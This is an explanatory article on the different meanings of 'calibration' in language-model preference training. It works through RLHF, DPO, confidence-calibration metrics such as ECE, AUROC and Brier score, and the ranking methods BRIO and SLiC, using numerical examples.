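# What "calibration" means in preference optimization: confidence, likelihood ranking and reward scale

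## Preference optimization and the uses of the word "calibrated"

Preference optimization is a stage of language model training in which developers adjust a model to favour the responses people prefer. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and usually after the model has been trained to imitate good example answers. The training data consist of comparisons in which a person, or sometimes another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

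Several methods of this kind have "calibrated" or "calibration" in their names. Most research on uncertainty uses the word to mean that confidence matches accuracy, so a model that is 80% confident in each of many answers should get about 80% of them right. In one family of preference methods, calibration instead means making the model's probabilities rank better responses above worse ones. In another, it sets the size of a reward that researchers compute from those probabilities. Neither definition depends on how often the model is right, so it takes argument and measurement to establish whether either kind of training changes a model's confidence, for better or worse.

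### Responses, likelihoods and rewards

Preference optimization treats a language model as a probability distribution over responses. Given a prompt x, the model π assigns each response y a probability π(y|x). *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) explains how this probability is calculated. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token's probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response, called the sequence likelihood. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.83 has a sequence likelihood of about 0.6. A hundred tokens at 0.9 each have a sequence likelihood of about 0.00003, so a tiny likelihood doesn't mean the response is bad. The model being trained is called the "policy", a term from reinforcement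 learning.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the recipe that much later work simplifies or amends. The OpenAI team turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps, with about 40 contractors as labelers. First, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), labelers wrote good answers, and the team trained the model on about 13,000 prompts to make those answers as likely as possible. Second, labelers ranked several of the model's outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team used the rankings to train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Third, the team trained the SFT model to earn high scores from the reward model using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each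 update can move the policy. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The team noted that this result reflects the preferences of a specific group of people, mostly the labelers and the researchers themselves, and not a broader notion of human values.

The second step needs a rule that connects rewards with choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It makes the probability that one response beats another depend on the difference between their rewards:

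P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Each preference pair in the data has two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen (y_w, for winner) and the other as rejected (y_l, for loser). Training the reward model means minimising −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) over all pairs, which makes the observed choices as probable as possible under the rule. This loss is still in ordinary use. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) gives it as the training objective for reward models, with PPO as the common next step.

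### A question with two answers

For example, suppose a short factual question has two candidate answers, A and B, exactly one of which is correct. The SFT model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, with a negligible probability for anything else. A hundred annotators compare the two answers; 80 prefer A and 20 prefer B. Such disagreement is normal. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), two human judges comparing pairs of summaries agreed 65% of the time in one comparison and 87% in another.

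If all 100 votes enter the training data, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when the predicted probability of a win for A equals the observed share, σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.8, so the reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The votes determine only this gap, so rewards of 0.69 and −0.69 fit them as well as 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100. By convention, many teams shift rewards so that they average zero, which gives 0.69 for A and −0.69 for B.

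### The objective and its best policy

A policy that simply chased reward would put all its probability on A. RLHF holds it back with a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the model at the start of preference training, the reference model π_ref, which is normally the SFT model. The objective is to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ), with y drawn from π

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under π of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on, and the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer.

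This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The best policy, π*, multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the reward and divides by Z(x), the sum of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. This follows from moving the reward inside the logarithm, which turns the objective into β log Z(x) − β · KL( π ‖ π* ). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, when π equals π*.

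With β = 1, answer A gets a weight of 0.6 × e^0.69 = 1.2 and answer B gets 0.4 × e^(−0.69) = 0.2. Their sum, Z, is 1.4, so the probabilities are 0.857 and 0.143. The objective at this policy is 0.34, compared with 0.14 for the reference model and 0.18 for a policy that always chooses A, where the penalty cancels most of the extra reward.

### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning against a separate reward model is laborious and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round it, which they called direct preference optimization (DPO). They solved the formula for π* backwards, for the reward:

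r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

So any reward function corresponds to a log-ratio between its best policy and the reference model, plus a term in Z that nobody can compute for a real model, since it sums over every possible response. That term depends on the prompt alone, however, and the Bradley–Terry rule uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Subtract one from the other and log Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute directly from the probabilities of two models:

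L_DPO = −log σ( β log[ π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] )

The implicit reward is log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), which measures, on a log scale, how much more or less likely training has made a response. DPO multiplies this by β, which Rafailov and colleagues count as part of the implicit reward and some later work leaves out. The language model therefore serves as its own reward model, and fitting it to preference pairs requires no sampling during training and no reinforcement learning. In Rafailov and colleagues' test on summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. The models had at most 6 billion parameters.

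In the two-answer case the policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance that A wins is 0.5. Each vote for A pushes A's likelihood up and B's down, and each vote for B does the reverse. The strength of each push is the probability that the current policy gives to the opposite vote. At the start, 80 votes push towards A and 20 towards B, all with strength 0.5, so the net push is towards A. As the predicted chance that A wins rises, each vote for A pushes less and each vote for B pushes more. Training converges when that chance reaches 0.8, where 80 pushes of strength 0.2 balance 20 pushes of strength 0.8.

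The policy's own final probabilities depend heavily on β. The figures below follow from the formula for π*, with the same votes throughout.

| β | Policy's probability of A | Policy's probability of B | Implicit reward of A | Implicit reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.664 | 0.336 | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| 1 | 0.857 | 0.143 | 0.36 | −1.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.960 | 0.040 | 0.47 | −2.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999994 | 0.0000006 | 0.51 | −13.35 |

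In every row, β times the gap between the implicit rewards is 1.39, and the predicted share of votes for A is 80%. These settings are ordinary. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for the summaries, and ran their sentiment experiments at values from 0.05 to 5. A real network may not reach these optima, but depending on β, the same human judgments are compatible with a policy that answers B a third of the time and with one that almost never does.

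Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to a reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy, so cancelling Z is harmless for RLHF's own purposes. In the two-answer case the implicit rewards still have definite values, because the two probabilities must sum to one. With β = 1 they are 0.36 and −1.03, found by subtracting log Z = 0.34 from 0.69 and −0.69. A real prompt has a vast number of possible responses, and the two in a preference pair hold only a tiny fraction of the total probability, so both can become less likely during training while the gap between them grows and the loss falls. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a defect and adds a term to the loss that ties each implicit reward to a target value.

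### Four things that "calibrated" compares

None of the numbers in this example is the probability that A is correct, though they look like degrees of belief in A. The reference model generates A with probability 0.6, the annotators favour it at a rate of 0.8, and a trained policy generates it with probability 0.857, 0.96 or nearly 1. All of these numbers would be the same if A were a popular misconception. Rafailov and colleagues use misconceptions to explain why anyone would want preference training: a developer may want a model to know about a false belief that half the population holds, but certainly does not want the model to assert it in half of its answers. Preference training deliberately moves probabilities away from the frequencies in the training text.

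Researchers in this field use "calibrated" for at least four comparisons:

- Confidence calibration compares a model's confidence in its answers with the share of those answers that are correct.
- Sequence-likelihood calibration compares the order in which a model's likelihoods rank several responses with the order of their quality.
- Reward-scale calibration compares the absolute size of the implicit reward with the size of a target reward.
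- Preference calibration compares the predicted probability that one response beats another with the share of people who choose it.

The standard reference for confidence calibration is *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which gives the example of 100 predictions at confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Expected calibration error, the usual score, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) uses "calibrated" in the preference sense. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer response A, a reward model that predicts 0.8 for that pair is perfectly calibrated in this sense. The arithmetic is the same, but the 0.8 is now a forecast of what people prefer rather than of whether an answer is correct. Likewise, when the 2022 paper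 describes some of its preference models as slightly under-confident, it is referring to their forecasts of human choices.

The ranking sense of "calibrated" goes back to Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*. They start close to the statistical meaning, reasoning that if SFT data held many good responses to each prompt, their relative frequencies would calibrate the model's probabilities. Most datasets hold only one, so the model gets no direct training in comparing plausible responses, and its likelihoods often rank them badly. They propose a method that trains the ranking, and Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) kept the word "calibration" when they applied the method to human preference data in *SLiC-HF*. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *BRIO*, wanted the same property in summarization models, with better summaries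 getting higher probability, but called such models "coordinated".

Titles are a poor guide to which sense of "calibration" a paper uses. The subtitle of *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), "Reward Calibration in RLHF", could describe Cal-DPO, but the paper is about confidence and accuracy. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) is also about confidence and accuracy, and its "calibration reward" favors consistent answers when the model is right and scattered ones when it is wrong. Xiao and colleagues do warn readers, in their review of related work, that calibration elsewhere refers to confidence and correctness, while theirs concerns rewards.

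*InfAlign* (2024) uses the word in a sense beyond these four. It calls a reward model miscalibrated when its scores fail to match the rank of each response among samples from the reference model. The paper tested this by sorting 100 responses to each of 10 prompts by score and plotting score against rank. For most prompts, the points deviated substantially from the diagonal. A reward model could fail this test and still predict human choices accurately, because the Bradley–Terry rule does not constrain how scores are distributed over a model's samples.

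## Confidence calibration: confidence matched to accuracy

A single answer is right or wrong, so it can't show whether a confidence of 0.8 was appropriate. Confidence calibration is a property of a large set of answers. Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as a condition on probabilities:

P( answer is correct | confidence = c ) = c, for every c from 0 to 1

A model is overconfident if fewer of its answers are correct than its confidence implies, and underconfident if more are. Calibration depends on the questions as well as the model, since a model may be calibrated on trivia but overconfident on medical questions.

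Multiple-choice questions allow a stricter test called classwise calibration, which applies the condition above to every option, not only the one the model ranks first. Among questions where a model gives option B a probability of 0.2, for example, B should be correct 20% of the time. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) uses both tests.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions with two options, A and B, always at a confidence of 0.8. It picks A 100 times and is right 90 times, then picks B 100 times and is right 70 times. It is right on 160 of the 200 questions, or 80%, so its confidence calibration is perfect. But A is the correct answer in 90% of the questions where the model gives A a probability of 0.8, and in 30% of those where it gives A a probability of 0.2. The classwise error is therefore 0.1 in both cases. The model gives B too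 much probability each time, and the errors cancel when a test pools the two letters.

### From rain forecasts to neural networks

The idea comes from weather forecasting. In 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the government astronomer of Western Australia, proposed that every forecast include a number showing how probable the forecaster thought it was. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) compared 85 forecasts of the probability of rain with how often it rained. The two were related, but Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

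Psychologists then studied the same property in other people, under names such as "realism of confidence" and "reliability". *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed this work and defined a calibrated judge much as machine-learning researchers now define a calibrated model. They found that weather forecasters were quite well calibrated and most other people overconfident. When people gave ranges that should have contained the true value 98% of the time, 20% to 50% of the true values fell outside. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, also judged American forecasters reliable. Lichtenstein and her co-authors thought daily practice might explain the forecasters' skill, but said there was little evidence on training.

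Guo and colleagues compared the calibration of older and modern neural networks. On a standard image dataset, the average confidence of a small network with a 1998 design closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

### Sources of confidence in a language model

A weather forecaster states one probability. A language model offers several numbers that could serve as its confidence, and they can disagree.

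For a multiple-choice question, researchers usually take the probability the model assigns to each option letter as the next token and rescale these probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.45, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02. The remaining 0.35 goes to tokens that don't answer the question, such as the first word of an explanation. The normalised confidence in A is 0.45 / 0.65, or 0.69. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) applies the same rule to any task with a fixed list of labels.

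Open questions have no fixed list of answer options, so Xie et al. let the model write an answer and then ask it whether the answer is correct, "Yes" or "No". The confidence is P(Yes) / ( P(Yes) + P(No) ), so probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.75. The method requires only one extra token per answer, but it measures the model's judgement of a finished answer, which may differ from how likely the model was to produce it.

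The sequence likelihood, the probability a model gives to the answer it wrote, can understate the model's confidence in that answer because many wordings share one meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) uses the capital of France as an example. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.35, "It's Paris" with 0.30, "The capital of France is Paris" with 0.25 and "Lyon" with 0.10. The model answers Paris 90% of the time, but no single wording has a likelihood above 0.35.

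The likelihood of a response is a worse measure of the model's confidence in its claims when the response is long, because it also reflects how predictable each choice of words was, and a model that is certain of a fact can still phrase it in many ways. Some researchers correct for length by taking the T-th root of the likelihood of a T-token response. For example, a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each have a likelihood of about 0.00003, and the hundredth root turns that back into 0.9. This makes responses of different lengths comparable, but it still measures the predictability of the wording, so a false claim in a stock phrase can score higher than a true one in unusual words.

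What a user wants is the total probability of every response that makes the same claim:

confidence in a claim = Σ π(y|x), summed over all responses y that make the claim

Nobody can list all those responses for a real model, but sampling gives an estimate. Nakkiran and colleagues ask a model the same question 50 times, sampling each response from the model's unaltered probabilities, and group the responses by meaning. For most mathematics answers, matching the text of the final result is enough. Elsewhere, a second language model extracts a short answer from each response. If 45 of the 50 responses amount to "Paris", the confidence is 0.9, and the test counts the question as correct if Paris is right. The results depend on how the responses are grouped.

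All of these are computed confidences. A model can also state its confidence, as in "I am 80% sure". According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), stated confidence is sometimes better calibrated than raw probabilities in models trained to follow instructions. It is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and it reflects both whether the model has a usable estimate of its own uncertainty and whether it reports that estimate accurately. A model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in its statements, or the reverse. Users normally see only the text, so they rely on the statements and on hints such as hedging or a refusal to answer. Some developers train stated confidence directly, with rewards that depend on whether the answer was right.

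Public evidence on the calibration of the newest models is scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results. They say they may have missed isolated cases.

### Expected calibration error

With a confidence and a verdict of right or wrong for each answer, a researcher can calculate the expected calibration error (ECE). The usual procedure sorts the answers into bins by confidence and weights each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign, by the number of answers in the bin:

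ECE = Σ_m ( n_m / n ) · | accuracy_m − confidence_m |

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 answers at 0.6, of which 60 are right. The first bin has a gap of 0.2 between confidence and accuracy, and the second has none. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

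The choice of bins can change the result. If 80 of the answers at 0.9 and 70 of those at 0.6 had been right, each bin would have a gap of 0.1 and the ECE would again be 0.10. With all 200 answers in one bin, however, the average confidence would be 0.75, the accuracy would be 75%, and the ECE would be zero. Guo and colleagues use bins of equal width, Xie and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, and Nakkiran and colleagues use a smoothed version without fixed bins, so ECE figures from different papers are only roughly comparable. ECE also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

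A more serious weakness is that a model can have an ECE of zero even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In the first example, 130 of the 200 answers were right. A model that reported 0.65 for every answer would have an ECE of zero, better than the 0.10 of the model that used two levels of confidence. Xiao, Hou and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that assigns 25% to each of four options whatever the question. Its classwise and confidence ECE are both zero, but it is right only a quarter of the time.

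Sequence likelihoods can also give a misleadingly low ECE. In *On Uncertainty Calibration and Selective Generation in Probabilistic Neural Summarization*, Zablotskaia, Phan and colleagues (2023) measured the ECE of a summarization model on three datasets. The average was about 0.6, which is very poor, when they treated single tokens as the predictions, and about 0.001 when they treated whole summaries as the predictions. The likely reason for the low value is that a whole summary has a likelihood close to zero and almost never matches the reference word for word, so confidence and accuracy are both near zero. They separately measured how well length-corrected likelihoods ranked summaries by quality.

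### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random confidences give 0.5 on average. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so it does not change if a model inflates them all but keeps their order.

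The table below compares different confidence levels for the same 200 answers, 130 of which are right. The last column is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Confidence attached to the answers | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for the first hundred, 0.6 for the second | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
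| 0.65 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.228 |
| 0.7 for the first hundred, 0.6 for the second | 0 | 0.55 | 0.225 |
| 0.98 for each right answer, 0.88 for each wrong one | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.271 |

The model in the last row is badly calibrated, but a user who double-checked every answer with confidence below 0.9 would catch every mistake. Although the model in the second row is perfectly calibrated, it gives all its answers the same confidence, so the user can't tell which ones to check. Poor calibration is often the easier problem to fix. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a network's confidences with one fitted parameter, was surprisingly effective on most of their datasets. That kind of adjustment can't separate answers that have the same confidence.

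In real models too, better discrimination can come with worse calibration. On the multiple-choice dataset CommonsenseQA, Xie et al. measured an AUROC of 0.833 for GLM-4-9B and 0.847 for the larger Qwen3-30B. Their ECEs were 0.025 and 0.124, so Qwen3-30B had slightly better discrimination but about five times the calibration error. The method of computing confidence also affects AUROC. Normalising the answer probabilities raised the average AUROC of Gemma-3-4B over seven tasks from 0.54 to 0.75, but it raised that of GLM-4-9B by only 0.001, and on a few tasks it made AUROC slightly worse.

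The Brier score reflects both properties. Lichtenstein and her co-authors describe how the meteorologist Allan Murphy split it into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy, which is 65% here, so it is 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.2275. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, which is 0.02 in the first row. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. The groups are right 70% and 60% of the time, so resolution is 0.0025. Adding uncertainty and calibration error and subtracting resolution gives 0.245. Correcting the first hundred confidences from 0.9 to 0.7 removes the calibration error and leaves resolution unchanged.

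Brier made a similar comparison with ten real forecasts in a period when it rained three times. Forecasting a 0.3 chance of rain every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42. The forecaster's actual probabilities scored 0.19. (Brier's original formula adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so its values are double those of the version in the table.)

### Proper scoring rules

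A scoring rule, or loss, is proper if reporting the true probability minimizes the expected loss, and strictly proper if no other forecast does as well. Squared error and log loss, which is the negative log of the probability given to what happened, are both strictly proper. For an event with a true probability of 0.7, the expected log loss is 0.61 for a forecast of 0.7, 0.63 for 0.6 and 0.76 for 0.9. Absolute error is not proper, because its expected value for the same event is lowest for a forecast of 1, so it rewards exaggeration. Brier wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself", and he wanted a rule that would give forecasters no reason to play the system.

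This is why training with log loss on correct answers favours calibration. On the hundred two-option questions where a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 and is right 70 times, its average log loss is 0.76. Lowering that probability to 0.7 on all hundred questions would reduce the loss to 0.61. This requires only lower confidence on questions of this kind, without identifying which 30 answers were wrong.

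Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for replacing its probabilities, such as changing every 0.9 to 0.7, lowers its expected loss. A calibrated predictor can still be far from the best possible one.

Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. One counterexample uses logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data. Half the cases are negative, spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are positive, spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of a positive is 0 below −1, exactly 0.5 from −1 to 1, and 1 above that. A smooth curve can't follow these steps, so the fitted model is severely miscalibrated even though it has the lowest log loss of any curve logistic regression can fit. A constant forecast of 0.5 is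 perfectly calibrated but has a higher loss.

### When this carries over to supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning minimises a proper loss, the log loss −log π(y|x) of whole example responses. Whether this produces calibrated confidence depends on several conditions.

For log loss to produce calibrated confidence, the training examples have to be correct and resemble the questions the model will be asked later. Log loss teaches a model the frequencies of answers in its training data, including misconceptions. A probability of 0.6 for answer A is a calibrated confidence only if all the examples are correct, because it then means that answers like A are right 60% of the time on questions the model can't tell apart.

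There also has to be enough data that a low training loss means a low loss on new questions. Without it, Guo and colleagues explain, a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can reduce the training loss further only by raising its confidence. In one of their runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on test images got worse. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large language models avoid this because their training sets are so large that training loss and test loss are almost the same. That argument fits pre-training better than fine-tuning, where there may be only thousands of examples.

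Finally, the model must be able to make the correction. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that this is harder for a model that writes one token at a time. To make answers meaning "Paris" less likely in all their wordings, the model has to adjust its probabilities from the first token, so it needs some estimate of what its answer will be before it starts writing. They prove that the grouped answers are calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would lower the loss. They do not prove that training reaches this point, though the assumption is plausible and has partial support.

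Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. They were not well calibrated when they reasoned step by step on mathematics problems. The theory predicts this, since a model usually can't predict its answer before it has worked through the steps. On school-level problems, the pre-trained models became underconfident. The most common answer among the 50 samples was almost always right, but far fewer than 50 samples gave it.

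The direct evidence on fine-tuning is narrower. Xie et al. used supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-4B, which had already been through reinforcement learning. They trained it on correct answers to the same seven tasks they later tested it on, and on questions about whether its answers were right. Its average ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034 and its AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879. The training data matched the test about as closely as possible, so these gains may not hold on unfamiliar questions. Nakkiran et al. found that Mistral-7B and a version of it with supervised fine-tuning were both fairly well calibrated, but a third version, trained further with DPO, was not.

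## Sequence-likelihood calibration: likelihood ranked by quality

Maximum-likelihood training can make a model well calibrated on short answers and still leave its likelihoods almost useless for telling a good summary from a bad one. The problem shows up in beam search, the standard procedure for finding a model's most probable output. Beam search extends several partial outputs in parallel, one token at a time, and keeps only the most probable ones. The number it keeps is the beam width. A wider beam tends to find more probable outputs, but beyond a certain width the output often gets worse, whereas it would improve if probability tracked quality.

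In *BRIO*, Liu and colleagues measured this with BART, a pre-trained model fine-tuned to summarize CNN and Daily Mail articles. They scored summaries with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary, here the highlights published with each article. The last column shows results for the model they trained to fix the problem.

| Beam width | ROUGE-1, BART | ROUGE-1, BRIO |
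|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.29 | 47.78 |
| 10 | 43.83 | 47.98 |
| 20 | 43.53 | 48.07 |
| 50 | 43.06 | 48.18 |
| 100 | 42.79 | 48.23 |

Another test measured BART's ranking directly, using the best and worst of its own candidate summaries for each article, as judged by ROUGE. The best averaged 53.99 on ROUGE-1 and the worst 33.48, yet BART gave the better summary a higher probability only 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

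Liu and colleagues blame the training target, a single reference summary per article, which doesn't train the model to rank other summaries. Training also differs from use, a mismatch known as exposure bias. In training, the model predicts each token from the reference text before it, but when it writes a summary, it continues from its own text, including any mistakes.

### BRIO's ranking loss

BRIO starts from a fine-tuned model and has it generate a set of varied candidate summaries for each training article. The candidates are S₁, S₂ and so on, sorted from the highest ROUGE score to the lowest. Training then minimises

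Σ max( 0, f(S_j) − f(S_i) + (j − i) · m ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Here f(S) is the log-likelihood of a candidate divided by a power of its length, and m is a margin. A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better candidate's f(S) exceeds the worse one's by the required amount, which is m for neighbours in the ranking and 4m for the first and fifth candidates.

A model trained on this loss alone could score summaries but could no longer write them, because writing requires accurate predictions for each token. Liu and colleagues therefore added the maximum-likelihood loss on the reference. Weighting the ranking loss 100 times as heavily as the maximum-likelihood loss gave the best results.

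After this training, the model assigned a higher likelihood to BART's best candidate than to its worst 79.6% of the time. On the harder task of ordering 16 candidates, the average rank correlation between likelihood and ROUGE rose from 0.047 for BART to 0.184 for BRIO. Each model ranked its own candidates, so these two figures come from different sets of summaries. When both models ranked the same candidates, written by a third model, the correlation rose from 0.121 to 0.277, which is a clear improvement but still weak.

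Since ROUGE both ranked the training candidates and scored the results, the gain could have come from exploiting the metric. Liu and colleagues tested this by training another version with candidates ranked by BERTScore, which compares meaning using a neural network's representations of words. This version's ROUGE-1 score was 47.53, nearly as high as the original's. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on ranking candidates by ROUGE, though the two metrics may share weaknesses.

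A ranking loss can stop a model from producing a phrase it learned from its data. In the test set, 331 of the 11,490 reference summaries contain the phrase "click here", left over from web links. BART wrote it in 96 of its summaries. BRIO, which is trained with the ranking loss, never did, probably because candidates containing the phrase rarely scored well on ROUGE.

### From "coordinated" to "calibrated"

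Liu and colleagues called models whose likelihoods ranked outputs by quality "coordinated", and used "calibration" only for the match between confidence and accuracy. They measured calibration separately, as the expected calibration error (ECE) of single-token predictions, and it also improved.

About six months later, Zhao and colleagues introduced sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC. They cited BRIO for the low correlation between probability and quality. BRIO had said that models lacked coordination, but Zhao and colleagues said that the models' sequence likelihood was "not being calibrated". Their paper doesn't report ECE or any other comparison of confidence with accuracy.

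The word "calibration" in SLiC was justified by the frequencies of good outputs, but a more frequent output can be worse. Suppose human writers produce a dull, acceptable summary of an article 60% of the time and an excellent one 10% of the time. A model that reproduced those frequencies would be calibrated in the statistical sense, but it would rank the dull summary above the excellent one. SLiC trains the model to rank outputs by quality, so it would push such a model away from the human frequencies.

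### How SLiC works

SLiC is a third stage of training, after pre-training and fine-tuning. First, the fine-tuned model generates candidates for every input in its own training set, 15 per input in most of the experiments. This happens once, before the new training starts, so it takes much less compute than generating new outputs throughout training, as reinforcement learning does.

The next step scores each candidate by its similarity to the reference. Zhao and colleagues computed this similarity from the model's own internal representations of the two texts. They matched every span of one, two, four or eight tokens in the candidate to the closest span in the reference, did the same in the other direction, and combined the results into one score. This method needs no second model and avoids training directly on the test metric, ROUGE. Scoring candidates by ROUGE instead improved on the fine-tuned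 model by only slightly more, 3.26% compared with 3.20%.

Training then adjusts the likelihoods to fit the similarity scores. Zhao and colleagues compared four losses for this step, using a model of about 500 million parameters on four summarization datasets. The gains below are relative improvements over the fine-tuned model in an average of ROUGE scores.

| Loss | Lowest when | Gain |
|---|---|---|
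| Rank | the better of two candidates leads by at least m in log-likelihood | 4.27% |
| Margin | the better of two candidates leads by at least m times the difference in similarity | 3.63% |
| List-wise | every candidate leads those below it by at least m times the difference in rank (BRIO's loss, without the length correction) | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | the likelihoods, rescaled to sum to one over the candidates, favour the most similar ones | 3.47% |

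They concluded from the rank loss's lead that the relative order of candidates matters more than the absolute value of their similarity to the reference. The evidence for this is thin. The list-wise loss also uses only the order, but it did slightly worse than the margin loss, which uses the similarity values. On the dataset of Reddit stories, all three alternatives had a higher ROUGE-1 than the rank loss. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that the simplest loss was at least as good as the others on average.

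The last part of the objective is a regularisation term to keep the model close to its fine-tuned state. Zhao and colleagues tried the maximum-likelihood loss on the reference and a KL penalty against the fine-tuned model, and the two worked equally well. Without either, about 85% of the gain remained.

### The hinge loss

The rank loss is an example of a hinge loss, which falls in a straight line until it reaches zero and then stays there. For a better response y_w and a worse response y_l it is

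L_rank = max( 0, m − log π(y_w|x) + log π(y_l|x) )

Suppose the better response has a log-likelihood of −20, the worse one has −18, and the margin m is 1. The loss is 1 + 20 − 18 = 3. Two much less probable responses, with log-likelihoods of −120 and −118, also give a loss of 3. The loss depends only on the difference, so it doesn't constrain how probable either response is. If training moves the first pair to −18.5 and −19.5, the better response leads by exactly 1 and the loss is zero.

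A lead of 1 in log-likelihood makes the better response e (about 2.7) times as probable as the worse one. Zhao and colleagues used a margin of 10 in their final recipe, which corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. That setting worked, but the similarity scores don't show that one summary is 22,000 times better than another, or that people would write it 22,000 times as often.

Hinge loss also treats divided opinion differently from DPO. In the earlier example, 80 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Without regularisation, if A leads B by d in log-likelihood, with d between −m and m, each vote for A contributes m − d to the loss and each vote for B contributes m + d. The average is 0.8(m − d) + 0.2(m + d) = m − 0.6d, which falls as d grows. Once d passes m, the votes for A contribute nothing, but the votes for B still contribute m + d, so the loss rises. The minimum is therefore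 at d = m. With m = 1, the trained policy gives A a probability of 0.73.

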